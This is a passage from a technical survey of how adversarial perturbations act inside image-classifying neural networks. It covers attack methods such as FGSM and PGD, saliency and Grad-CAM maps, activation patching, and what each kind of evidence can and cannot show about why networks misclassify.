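# How adversarial perturbations act inside neural networks, and whether knowing this can make networks robust

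## What an adversarial perturbation is, and what explaining its internal effect would take

A neural network is a program built from layers of simple numerical units. The connections between units have strengths, called weights, which are set by training on examples. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the network's input, chosen to make the network err even though the correct answer has not changed. The changed input is called an adversarial example. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. The change to a picture can be too faint for a person to notice. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (Akhtar, Mian and colleagues, 2021) dates the discovery to 2013 and reports that attacked networks generally give their wrong answers with high confidence.

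Random changes of the same size rarely do this. Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) explain in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* that most networks fail on noisy images only when the noise is very strong. As a control, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, trained a network to read handwritten digits while randomly adding or subtracting a fixed amount at every pixel, then attacked it with chosen changes. It still misread 86.2% of the attacked digits, against 89.4% for a network of the same kind trained without the noise. Random changes push a unit's output up at some pixels and down at others, so over many pixels their effects nearly cancel, whereas the changes in a chosen perturbation push the output in the same direction and their effects add up.

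### The size limit

Let $x$ be an image, written as a list of numbers between 0 and 1 (one per pixel and colour), and let $f(x)$ be the label that the network gives it. In the definition that Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) use in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, the image $x+\delta$ is an adversarial example if

$$f(x+\delta)\neq f(x)\quad\text{and}\quad \|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon .$$

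Here $\delta$ is the perturbation, $\varepsilon$ is the attacker's budget, and $\|\cdot\|_p$ is a norm, a way of measuring size. Neither condition includes the correct label, so the definition relies on the size limit to keep that label unchanged. If $\varepsilon$ is small enough, no permitted change can turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, so a new label on a correctly classified image must be a mistake. This is a rough convention about human eyesight. Carlini and Wagner (2016) say in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that no norm measures perceived similarity perfectly. Akhtar and colleagues add that the definition leaves out some real attacks, such as a conspicuous patch placed in the scene or an image synthesised from scratch.

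The choice of norm determines which changes count as small. $L_0$ is the number of altered pixels, regardless of how much each one changes, so an attacker limited in $L_0$ can change a few pixels completely. $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single value, so an attacker limited in $L_\infty$ can alter the whole image as long as no value changes by more than $\varepsilon$. $L_2$ is straight-line distance, and it allows a mixture of larger changes to some pixels and smaller changes to others.

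Two changes to an image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, illustrate the difference. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in all. One change turns a single black pixel white, and the other shifts every value by 8/255, the most common $L_\infty$ limit for this collection.

| Norm | One pixel from black to white | Every value shifted by 8/255 |
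|---|---|---|
| $L_0$ (pixels changed) | 1 | 1,024 |
| $L_2$ (straight-line distance) | 1.73 | 1.74 |
| $L_\infty$ (largest single change) | 1 | 0.031 |

The two changes are almost the same size measured by $L_2$, though one is a white dot and the other is a faint haze over the whole picture. Both kinds of change can fool a network. *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) reports that altering one pixel could push 68.36% of CIFAR-10 test images into at least one wrong class. The figure was 16.04% on ImageNet, whose photographs are larger and fall into 1,000 classes.

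Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues separate two problems that an attacker might solve. One is to find the smallest perturbation that changes the label; the other is to find the perturbation that does the most damage within a fixed $\varepsilon$. The smallest perturbation stops just past the boundary between two classes, while the most damaging one goes further, so the two may have rather different effects inside the network.

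### How an attacker finds the perturbation

Training adjusts a network's weights $\theta$ to lower a loss $L(\theta,x,y)$, a number that is large when the network gives little probability to the correct class $y$ of an image $x$. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise the loss. To choose the changes, the attacker uses the gradient $\nabla_x L$, which lists how fast the loss rises as each input value increases.

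Goodfellow and colleagues turned this into a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x+\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

Because the formula keeps only the sign of the gradient, every input value moves by the full $\varepsilon$, up or down, whichever raises the loss. To a first approximation, the loss then rises by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, so many small entries can add up to a large increase. In the best-known example, changing each pixel value by the smallest amount an 8-bit image can record makes a network label a picture of a panda as a gibbon.

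FGSM relies on the gradient at the starting image to stay accurate over the whole step, and in a deep network it often does not. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack. For an $L_\infty$ limit each step is

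$$x^{(t+1)}=\Pi\Big(x^{(t)}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{(t)},y)\big)\Big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ moves any value that has strayed more than $\varepsilon$ from the original back to the edge of the permitted range. Stevinson and colleagues, for instance, use steps of $\varepsilon/4$, fifty of them, and start over five times from different points.

Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times around each of several images and found many different perturbations with nearly equal final losses. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. An attack can prove that a network is vulnerable, but its failure proves little. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) notes that robust accuracy, the share of inputs still classified correctly under attacks of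 a stated kind and size, is an upper bound because someone may yet find a stronger attack.

So far any wrong label counts as success. A targeted attack aims at one particular wrong class $t$. The attacker computes the loss for $t$ instead of $y$ and steps downhill, as in the targeted form of FGSM that *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) sets beside the original:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x-\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,t)\big).$$

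Targeted attacks are harder than untargeted ones. In the experiments of *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026), they needed on average two to four times the mean squared change. But they are well suited to studying mechanisms, because the experimenter knows beforehand which class's score has to rise.

Adversarial training defends a network by repeatedly generating adversarial examples against its current weights and training it on them with their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues describe this as two nested problems, where the inner one searches for the perturbation that raises the loss most and the outer one searches for weights that keep that loss low. In Goodfellow and colleagues' digit experiment, adversarial training cut the error on attacked images from 89.4% to 17.9%, whereas training with random noise barely helped.

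### From pixels to label

Between the image and the label lies a chain of layers. Each one takes a list of numbers from the layer before it (in some designs from several earlier layers), multiplies and adds according to its weights, and passes the results through a simple non-linear function, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The number that a unit puts out for a given input is its activation, and the activations of a layer together form a vector $h^{(l)}$. An image therefore crosses the network as a sequence of vectors,

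$$x \to h^{(1)} \to h^{(2)} \to \dots \to h^{(k)},$$

of which the last holds one score per class. Carlini and Wagner use the usual name for these scores, logits; a final function converts them into probabilities, and the highest wins.

A convolutional layer, the most common type in image networks, groups its units into channels. Each channel applies one small filter at every position in the image, so its activations form a grid that shows where the filter's pattern occurs. One filter might give high values at vertical edges, another at patches of fur.

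Single channels are often the wrong unit of analysis, since one channel may respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore usually speak of features, properties of the input that the network represents, and model each as a direction in a layer's activation space. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, write the activation vector as a weighted sum,

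$$h=\sum_i a_i\,v_i+b ,$$

where $v_i$ is the direction for feature $i$ (they write it $\vec f_i$), $a_i$ is how strongly the feature is present, and $b$ is a constant. This is a hypothesis about networks and holds only approximately, but it has support: Stevinson and colleagues cite experiments in which moving the activations along such a direction changes the output as expected. The sum may have more terms than the layer has dimensions, in which case the directions overlap (superposition).

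With this notation the object of study is easy to state. It is the difference between the two runs at each layer,

$$\Delta h^{(l)} = h^{(l)}(x+\delta)-h^{(l)}(x).$$

The norm limits only the change to the image. At the output, the difference between the network's responses to the clean and perturbed images is large enough to reorder the logits. In the layers between, that difference has to grow, shift toward a direction to which later layers are especially sensitive, or both.

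### Four questions about one attacked image

Suppose a network correctly labels a photograph of a lemon on a kitchen table. After a PGD attack with a limit of 8/255, the photograph looks the same to a person, but the network labels it "tennis ball". (This case and the numbers below are invented.) An investigator has the network's weights and a full record of the activations from both runs.

*Where do the activations change?* Subtracting one record from the other shows this. For example, the first eight layers might differ only slightly, while in the ninth layer channel 40 rises from 0.2 to 3.1 over the lemon's skin. Saliency and activation maps, which show places in the image that matter to the output, also address this question. Such comparisons will always find a difference, since almost every layer changes a little, but the largest difference may be in a channel that later layers barely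 use.

*What does the change represent?* The investigator collects the ordinary photographs that activate channel 40 most strongly and finds felt, peaches and tennis balls. The perturbation may therefore have added "fuzzy" to the network's representation of the lemon. This interpretation is uncertain because it comes from ordinary photographs, and the attacked photograph is not ordinary. The channel may also represent other features that didn't appear in the collection.

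To find out whether the change causes the error, the investigator has to intervene. Activation patching does this by copying activations from one run into another. Here, the investigator runs the attacked image again with channel 40 held at its values from the clean run. If the label returns to "lemon", the error depended on that channel. If it stays "tennis ball", either the rise was a by-product or another channel has the same effect in parallel. The reverse patch, which puts the attacked values into the clean run, tests whether the channel can produce the error by itself.

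Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026) demonstrate patching on sound recordings rather than attacked images in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*. They copied the output of one early module from a run on a vacuum cleaner recording into a run on rain. The logit for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753 and the prediction flipped. A patch has to be small to be informative. In a simple chain of layers, restoring one whole layer to its clean values always restores the clean answer, because everything later depends on that layer alone. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) argues that a network need not use a channel for its answer just because an investigator can read a property from it.

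*Why did training leave the network sensitive to this?* If the patch works and channel 40 is responsible, the investigator still has to explain why a change of 8/255 could drive it so high, and why later layers give fuzz so much weight. A faint texture, invisible to people, may really have accompanied tennis balls in the training photographs, so using it helped the network classify them. Or the layer may have had to represent more features than it has dimensions, so the direction for fuzz overlaps with dozens of others that an attacker can nudge. Patching this one trained network probably won't show which explanation is right. The investigator would have to train other networks, on altered data or with wider layers, and attack those.

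### What a mechanistic account should deliver

A mechanistic account is a general claim about how perturbations act inside networks, so it needs more than answers to the four questions for one lemon. We can ask three things of such an account.

An explanation should predict the perturbation before anyone runs the attack, because an account written afterwards can fit whatever the attack produced. It should also be concise, since a complete list of a network's weights and operations also "predicts" everything. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) grants that such a list is accurate and falsifiable, but does not count it as a good explanation because the list treats every input separately and so unifies nothing.

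The explanation should hold up when tested by intervention. Removing the supposed cause should reduce the vulnerability, and strengthening it should make the vulnerability worse. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists problems with patching, including redundant pathways and clean values that do not fit the activations around them, and recommends patching unrelated activations as a control. In the lemon example, that would mean also patching channel 41 and finding no effect.

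The explanation should also hold for other inputs and other models. Explanations of network internals tend to be weak in this respect. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that an intervention which steers one model may fail on another. Adversarial examples are an unusually good test of this because they often transfer, meaning that an example made for one network also fools another. An explanation of the mechanism should predict when that will happen.

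The explanation by Stevinson and colleagues passes all three, at least in a small-scale setting. Their networks only had to decide which of several groups of numbers had the largest sum. They calculated the best perturbation in advance from the arrangement of the feature directions, and PGD found nearly the same one (cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match and random directions scored 0). When they gave the network enough dimensions to keep the classes apart, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example. The rate at which adversarial examples transferred between separately trained networks rose from 5% to 98% as the arrangements of their feature directions became more similar.

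In small models, Gorton and Lewis could alter the overlap between features and see how robustness changed, and they could also alter robustness and see how the overlap changed. In ResNet18, an image classifier of realistic size, they could not alter the overlap directly, so they could only change robustness and look for an effect on an indirect measure of overlap.

Salvatore and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that there was still no consensus on why adversarial examples exist, and Stevinson and colleagues expect several causes to act together. Salvatore and colleagues propose that networks are sensitive because any image lies close to every class. They estimate that the images a standard CIFAR-10 network confidently assigns to a class spread over about 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions, while natural images of that class fill roughly 20. Even if this explanation is right, it addresses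 only why the network is sensitive. It does not identify the channel that turned the lemon into a tennis ball, and it leaves the other three questions open.

In *Deep neural network loses attention to adversarial images*, Kotyan and Vargas (2021) called for a deeper understanding of what attacks do to networks, to help improve defences. But almost all their evidence was about where in the image the networks attended.

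## What saliency and activation maps found, and what they could not show

A heat map is the easiest way to see which parts of a picture matter to a classifier. It colours each place in the picture according to a number computed for that place. Kotyan and Vargas compared two kinds of heat map, which measure rather different things, on clean and attacked images.

### What the maps measure

A saliency map records a gradient, much like the one an attacker computes, but for the score of a class instead of the loss. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) presented it as a way to highlight the areas of one image that matter for one class. If $S_c(x)$ is the network's score for class $c$, the value at pixel $(i,j)$ is

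$$SM_c(x)_{ij}=\max_{\text{colour}}\frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_{ij,\text{colour}}},$$

where the maximum picks whichever of the pixel's three colour values has the steepest slope. A high value means that a slight increase there would quickly raise the score. It doesn't mean that the pixel has contributed much to the score so far. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, work through the case of a linear model, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Its gradient is simply the list of weights, so its saliency map is the same for a photograph of a dog as for a blank page.

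Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Grad-CAM*, starts from the channels of a convolutional layer, usually the last one. Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the activation of channel $k$ at position $(i,j)$, and let $Z$ be the number of positions. The method first finds how strongly each channel pushes the class score up, averaged over the picture, and then adds the channels together with those weights:

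$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad L^c_{ij}=\max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k_{ij}\Big).$$

The map is bright where channels that favour the class are active, so unlike a saliency map, it combines a feature's relevance to the class with its presence in the picture. The map is also coarse, because the last layer had a grid of only 14 × 14 positions in the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used. An older method, class activation mapping (CAM), uses the network's final weights in place of $\alpha_k^c$. It works only for networks that average each channel over the picture and pass the averages straight to the class scores.

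Both kinds of map are computed for a given class and a given image. After an attack, the relevant classes are the true class and the adversarial class, which is the wrong one the network now outputs. A full comparison therefore takes four maps, with each class mapped on both the clean image and the attacked image.

### The conflicting-salience hypothesis

The idea that Kotyan and Vargas set out to test came from *Understanding the One-pixel Attack* (Vargas and Su, 2019). Vargas and Su wanted to know how changing one pixel of a CIFAR-10 image could alter the output of a ResNet, a deep convolutional network. They ran the network on both images, subtracted the activations layer by layer, and kept the largest difference at each position:

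$$PM^{(l)}_{ij}=\max_k\big|\Delta h^{(l)}_{k,ij}\big| .$$

They called the result a propagation map. They describe the differences as absolute in the abstract, but their printed formula has no absolute-value signs. In a successful attack, the difference started as a dot and spread through the layers. In the last layer, it strongly affected more than a quarter of the grid.

Moving the changed pixel so that the attack failed sometimes made the difference die out within the network, but not always. In one failed attack, the difference spread at least as strongly as in the successful one, and the network's confidence in the right answer fell from 99% to 52%. In another, it spread in much the same way, but confidence fell only from 100% to 99%. Over 1,000 trials, 318 successful and 682 failed, the average differences looked too similar to tell the two groups apart, though the pixels in failed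 attacks tended to lie further from the centre of the image.

The pixel's position mattered a good deal, however. Vargas and Su took each of the 1,638 successful attacks on ResNet and applied the same change to another pixel. The attack worked 3.1% of the time at a random pixel and 31.3% of the time at one of the eight neighbouring pixels. Their explanation is that the weak point is a receptive field, the patch of the image that a convolutional unit takes input from, and neighbouring pixels mostly fall in the same receptive fields.

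From these results, they guessed that a perturbation works by distraction, creating a second salient place that competes with the object. They named this the conflicting-salience hypothesis and left its link to saliency maps as an open question. The hypothesis does not easily explain their failed attacks, which show that a large, widespread disturbance in the last layer is not enough to change the label.

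### What Kotyan and Vargas saw

Kotyan and Vargas also used a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. They attacked it with PGD and with the pixel attack, which makes large changes to a few pixels and uses only the network's outputs, not its gradients. They then drew saliency maps and Grad-CAM maps for the true and the adversarial class.

| Map | Class | After the pixel attack | After PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
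| Saliency | True | Almost unchanged | Diffuse around the object |
| Saliency | Adversarial | Shifts to the changed pixels | Diffuse around the object |
| Grad-CAM | True | Almost unchanged | Strongly distorted |
| Grad-CAM | Adversarial | Drawn to the changed pixels or away from them | Close to the true-class map of the clean image |

The pixel attack fits the magician story fairly well. The evidence for the true class stays where it was, and a rival bright spot appears for the adversarial class, often at the changed pixel. PGD fits the story badly. When the network misclassifies the attacked image, the Grad-CAM map for the wrong class covers the same region as before, so the network is still relying on the object but getting it wrong. Kotyan and Vargas conclude that PGD leaves the region of interest in place and manipulates the activations inside the layers. They still count both results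 as support for conflicting salience because both attacks disturb the maps, but the hypothesis predicts very little if it is confirmed whether or not the bright region moves.

One of their observations may result partly from how class scores are calculated. In some pixel attacks, the activation map of one class moves away from the changed pixel while that of another class concentrates on it, and they infer that the network has learned complementary features. But the class scores in their formulas are probabilities, which sum to one. If two classes hold nearly all the probability, anything that raises one lowers the other by about the same amount, so the gradients for the two classes are roughly equal and opposite regardless of which features the network has learned.

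They call for a deeper understanding because of this difference between the two attacks, which they think helps explain why some defences stop one attack and not another, though they tested no defences. The two attacks also differ in both norm and what the attacker knows, so we can't tell from the comparison which of these keeps the region of interest from moving.

An earlier result seems to contradict the distorted true-class maps. Selvaraju and colleagues perturbed a picture of a dog and a cat until VGG-16, another convolutional network, classified it as an airliner with a probability above 0.9999. The probability of "boxer", the dog's breed, dropped from 0.40 to about $10^{-20}$, yet the Grad-CAM maps for the dog and the cat still highlighted the right animals. The two findings may be compatible, since Grad-CAM depends on how the class score would respond to a change in each channel, not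 on how high the score is. A map can therefore keep its shape even when the class's probability becomes tiny, especially if each map is scaled to its own brightest point for display.

### Promotion and suppression

To make a network say "tennis ball" instead of "lemon", a perturbation can lower the score for lemon, raise the score for tennis ball, or do some of each. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression*, measured which of these each part of a perturbation does. They cut the image into squares of 13 × 13 pixels. For each square they removed the perturbation there, kept it everywhere else, and ran the network again. Let $Z_{t_0}$ and $Z_t$ be the logits of the true and the target class, $x'$ the attacked image, and $\delta_i$ the part of the perturbation inside square $i$. Then

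$$d_{0,i}=\max\{Z_{t_0}(x'-\delta_i)-Z_{t_0}(x'),\ \xi\},\qquad d_{t,i}=\max\{Z_t(x')-Z_t(x'-\delta_i),\ \xi\}.$$

So $d_0$ is how much the true class recovers when the square is cleaned, and $d_t$ is how much the target class loses. The small positive number $\xi$ replaces negative values. The sum $s_i=d_{0,i}+d_{t,i}$ is the square's sensitivity, and the promotion-suppression ratio is

$$r_i=\log_2\frac{d_{t,i}}{d_{0,i}} .$$

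Above 1, the square does at least twice as much for the target as against the true class, and Xu and colleagues call it promotion-dominated. Below −1 it is suppression-dominated, and in between it is balanced. Suppose the attacked lemon gives logits of 4.0 for "lemon" and 9.0 for "tennis ball", and cleaning square A changes them to 4.5 and 7.0. Then $d_0=0.5$ and $d_t=2.0$. (These numbers, like those for squares B and C, are invented.)

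| Square | $d_0$ | $d_t$ | $r$ | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 | Promotion |
| B | 1.2 | 0.3 | −2 | Suppression |
| C | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.58 | Balanced |

They applied the method to 5,000 adversarial examples, made with four attacks against two ImageNet networks, and compared the squares with CAM maps. Suppressing squares tended to lie where the true class had its strongest evidence in the clean image, and promoting squares where the target class had its strongest evidence in the attacked image. Where the two regions overlapped, the squares were mostly balanced. When they attacked the same photograph of a spaniel with different target classes, the location of the promoting squares changed with the target.

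They also measured the share of a perturbation's $L_2$ norm that falls in the brightest 30% of a class activation map. An attack that concentrates on a few groups of pixels scored highest, and an iterated version of FGSM scored lowest. The scores are slightly misleading because a perturbation spread evenly over the image would already score $\sqrt{0.3}\approx 0.55$.

More telling experiments restricted where an attack could act. They discarded the least sensitive squares and ran the attack again on the rest. For the attack of Carlini and Wagner on a ResNet, the average number of altered values fell from 268,117 to 21,103, every attack still succeeded, and the $L_2$ size barely rose (from 0.697 to 0.727). But when they confined an attack to the true class's brightest region, it needed a much larger perturbation. In their example, which changes the predicted class from flatworm to knot, the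 largest distortion rose from 0.25 to 1.2. Covering up the evidence for the flatworm evidently took large changes, and the attack also needed places where it could build evidence for the knot.

Redundancy can make this method's results misleading, as it can with patching. If either of two squares is enough to keep the score for "tennis ball" high, cleaning only one barely lowers it, so both look unimportant.

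### A place on the picture is not a feature

The PGD result is the clearest example of heat maps missing the cause of an error. The highlighted region stays on the object even though the label changes, so a shift in that region cannot explain the misclassification.

The formula for Grad-CAM shows how this can happen. Suppose that in the clean run, only a channel for citrus rind contributes at one spot on the lemon's skin, with an activation of 3.1 and a weight of 0.4 for "lemon". The map for "lemon" then has the value 3.1 × 0.4 = 1.24 at that spot. Suppose that in the attacked run, only channel 40, the one for fuzz, contributes there, with the same activation and a weight of 0.4 for "tennis ball". The map for "tennis ball" also has the value 1.24 there. Because Grad-CAM sums over channels, the maps don't show that a different channel contributed in each run.

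Knowing where a heat map is bright is often enough to identify the feature a network uses. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, and its maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. They traced this to the training photographs, in which 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they rebalanced the photographs, accuracy on a fairer test rose from 82% to 90%. With an imperceptible perturbation, the location doesn't reveal the feature, because a person looking at the bright region sees the same object as in the original image.

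Xu and colleagues partly filled this gap with network dissection, which labels channels with nameable concepts. It uses photographs in which people have marked, pixel by pixel, where each colour, material, object and so on appears. For each channel, it finds the areas where activation is in the channel's top 5%, then divides their overlap with the area marked for a concept by the total area the two cover. A channel counts as a detector for its best-matching concept if this fraction exceeds 0.04.

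They then attacked these photographs with PGD and ranked the channels of a 152-layer ResNet by how much their areas of strong activation changed. The most sensitive channels matched nameable concepts better than randomly chosen channels did, with $p<0.05$ in most comparisons. This link between sensitivity and concept matching was stronger in deep layers. When an attack made the network classify an airliner as a seashore, the last block's airplane detector responded less and its beach detector responded more. The response of a blue detector in an early layer hardly changed, presumably because both sky and sea are blue.

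Unlike the heat maps, this provides evidence about content, but the evidence is rough. An overlap of 4% is a low threshold for saying that a channel detects airplanes, and the labels, like the one for fuzz, come from ordinary photographs.

### One point and one layer

A gradient describes the network at a single input, but an attack moves some distance from that input. For example, a unit that outputs zero for negative totals might have a total of −0.5 on the clean image. Its slope there is zero, so it contributes nothing to the clean saliency map. If the perturbation raises the total by 2, the unit outputs 1.5 and may help to change the label. The attacked image's map will include the unit's contribution, but it will reflect only the unit's state after the change.

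Integrated gradients, one of the methods that Adebayo and colleagues tested, can repair this for pixels. It averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline image to the image of interest, and nothing prevents an investigator from using the clean image as the baseline. Input value $i$ then receives

$$\delta_i\int_0^1\frac{\partial S_c(x+a\,\delta)}{\partial x_i}\,da ,$$

and these amounts add up exactly to the change in the class score. The result is a full account of which parts of the perturbation moved the score. It still has nothing to offer about which features carried the effect.

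Kotyan and Vargas write that PGD makes intermediate layers lose attention for the correct class, but they drew activation maps only for the last convolutional layer. Those maps reflect the combined effect of all the earlier layers, so they can't show where the disruption began. Cantareira, Mello and Paulovich (2021), in *Explainable Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks Using Activation Profiles*, built a tool to help locate it. The tool reduces each layer's response to an image to a single number, chosen so that similar responses get similar numbers, and plots these numbers as a line across the layers. The user looks for the layer where the lines for a clean image and its attacked copy diverge, then inspects that layer's units. Cantareira and colleagues argue that patterns drawn over the input are not enough for studying attacks, because the origin of those patterns also needs explaining.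 They also concede that one number can't capture all the information in a layer, so the point where the lines diverge only suggests which layer to inspect.

*Eigen-CAM* (2020) infers from maps alone that perturbations affect the final classifying layers more than the convolutional ones. Its method uses principal components, the main patterns of variation in the convolutional activations, and ignores the class scores. In two attacked images, these maps hardly changed while Grad-CAM maps did. Two images are very little evidence. The maps could also miss a change in the convolutional layers if a perturbation left the main pattern of activation alone and altered a weaker one to which the classifying layers are very sensitive.

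### Would an untrained network give the same map?

Kotyan and Vargas made their saliency maps with guided backpropagation rather than the plain gradient. Guided backpropagation discards every negative gradient during the backward pass through the network's non-linear units, which makes the maps look cleaner. But Selvaraju and colleagues had already noticed that, for a picture of a cat and a dog, the method produced nearly identical maps for "cat" and "dog".

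Adebayo and colleagues tested whether such maps depend on what the network has learned. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back, and compared the maps at each stage. Plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation maps did not change in any network or dataset they tried, no matter how many layers they randomized. For a network trained on X-rays of children's bones, the guided backpropagation map from the trained weights was practically indistinguishable from the one produced with random weights.

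In a second test they trained networks on shuffled labels. The networks memorised the training images but did no better than chance on new ones. The guided maps still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as they would for a network that had learned to recognise digits. Adebayo and colleagues compare guided backpropagation to an edge detector, a standard image filter that needs no training, and the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) says the method essentially is one.

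If that is right, Kotyan and Vargas's finding that PGD gave diffuse saliency for both the true class and the adversarial class needs to be re-examined. PGD scatters faint, high-contrast speckle over the whole picture, and an edge detector gives a more diffuse result on a speckled picture than on a clean one, whichever class the investigator has in mind. This explanation fits their pixel-attack result less well, because an edge detector would mark a glaring pixel in the maps for both classes, but they saw a clear change only for the adversarial class. Their Grad-CAM results don't have this problem, because Grad-CAM passed both tests. Drawing the same guided maps with an untrained ResNet would be an easy control.

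Yona and Greenfeld (2021) defend guided backpropagation in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, arguing that the failure may come from the images rather than the method. If an image contains a single centred object, a good map of a trained network highlights the object, but a random network may respond to it too because there is nothing else in the image. The two maps can then agree without the method being at fault. Yona and Greenfeld therefore built tasks where one known part of the image determines the label. In one task, each image joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the espresso. The guided backpropagation map of the trained network highlighted the espresso, while the map of a random network covered both photographs. On such tasks, guided backpropagation did as well as the plain gradient.

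Yona and Greenfeld show that guided maps can depend on training. Their result doesn't establish this for the maps of PGD, however, because a CIFAR-10 picture generally shows one object that fills much of the frame, and they expect trained and random networks to give similar maps for such pictures. They also think the randomisation test may be too weak to rank methods at all. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) nonetheless later ran the test on maps from an image classifier designed to be interpretable patch by patch. It found little similarity between the maps before and after randomisation, so these maps do depend on the trained weights. Like Grad-CAM's maps, they show where the evidence is in the image but don't identify what it is.

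### Maps that change while the label stays

Every comparison of clean and attacked maps assumes that a change in the map is related to the error. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, showed that the map can change without an error. They searched for small perturbations that changed the map as much as possible but kept the predicted label the same, and tested them on 512 correctly classified ImageNet photographs. In one, the network still classified a trailer truck correctly, but the bright region of the map moved to a cloud above the truck.

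This is possible because the class score and the map depend on different derivatives. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the score by roughly $\nabla S\cdot\delta$, which depends on the slope. It changes the map by roughly $H\delta$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slope changes. The slope can change sharply in a direction in which the score does not rise.

Even random noise changed which pixels ranked as most salient. When Ghorbani and colleagues randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most salient pixels stayed in the top 1,000, though the overall shape of the maps mostly survived. Since 8/255 is also the usual limit for PGD on CIFAR-10, some of the diffusion that Kotyan and Vargas saw might appear with harmless noise of the same size. We can't tell from their figures, which compare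 clean images only with successful attacks.

The conclusion to draw from this depends on what the map is for. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, hold that an explanation valid at one point should stay roughly constant nearby. A doctor reading a map of a scan would surely agree. Ghorbani and colleagues defend the maps against their own result, arguing that a saliency map correctly shows the network's sensitivity at one input, both before and after the perturbation, and that the network is fragile rather than the map. Their view is better for studying attacks, because a map that stayed constant while the network's sensitivity changed would be useless. But since harmless perturbations may also change the map, an investigator needs to compare their effects before attributing a change in the map to the change in label.

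Some researchers have built attacks that change the label but keep the CAM map of the predicted class intact, so that map does not reveal the attack. Xu and colleagues think these attacks are harder to hide than they seem, because the maps still differ when one looks at both the true and the target class.

### Looking and intervening

Kotyan and Vargas judged their maps by eye, from a handful of images in each figure, which is an unreliable way to assess such maps. When Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights in several blocks of a network that had recognised a bird, the bird's outline was still visible in the integrated-gradients map. Yet the map's signed values had lost all correlation with the original ones almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

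Even a large, carefully measured set of maps would not show whether losing focus on the true class causes the network to misclassify the input. Testing this would require restoring that focus, for example by activation patching, and checking whether the network then predicts the correct label.

In the last convolutional layer, Xu and colleagues masked ten units that were both sensitive to attack and matched to nameable concepts. They then attacked 1,000 test images with PGD.

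| Units masked | Accuracy on clean images | After 10 PGD steps | After 100 PGD steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 41.7% | 15.7% |
| Ten at random | 77.0% | 40.5% | 14.3% |
| Ten sensitive and nameable | 75.9% | 60.1% | 33.6% |

Masking random units did not improve robustness, so the gain depends on which units are masked. This is better causal evidence than any of the heat maps provide. But lengthening the attack from 10 to 100 steps cut the masked network's accuracy nearly in half, and a longer or better-designed attack might have removed much of the rest. The attack also looks weak, since an undefended network still classified 41.7% of the images correctly after ten steps. Xu and colleagues call the result preliminary.

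## The view that small errors grow from layer to layer

A perturbation of 8/255 changes each pixel only slightly, but by the last layers the activations from the clean and the attacked image can differ greatly. Some researchers think this growth explains the error. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, describe a perturbation that grows at each layer until the network's responses to things that aren't in the picture overwhelm its responses to the real object. On this view, the jump in channel 40 in the lemon example would be the result of small errors that grew over many layers.

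### Many small changes in one sum

The arithmetic starts with a single unit. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the unit's total, the weighted sum of its inputs, by $\sum_i w_i\delta_i$. The worst case, as in FGSM, moves every input by the full $\varepsilon$, with signs that match the weights. As Goodfellow and colleagues point out, the total then changes by

$$\varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^{n}|w_i|=\varepsilon\,m\,n,$$

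where $n$ is the number of inputs and $m$ the mean absolute weight.

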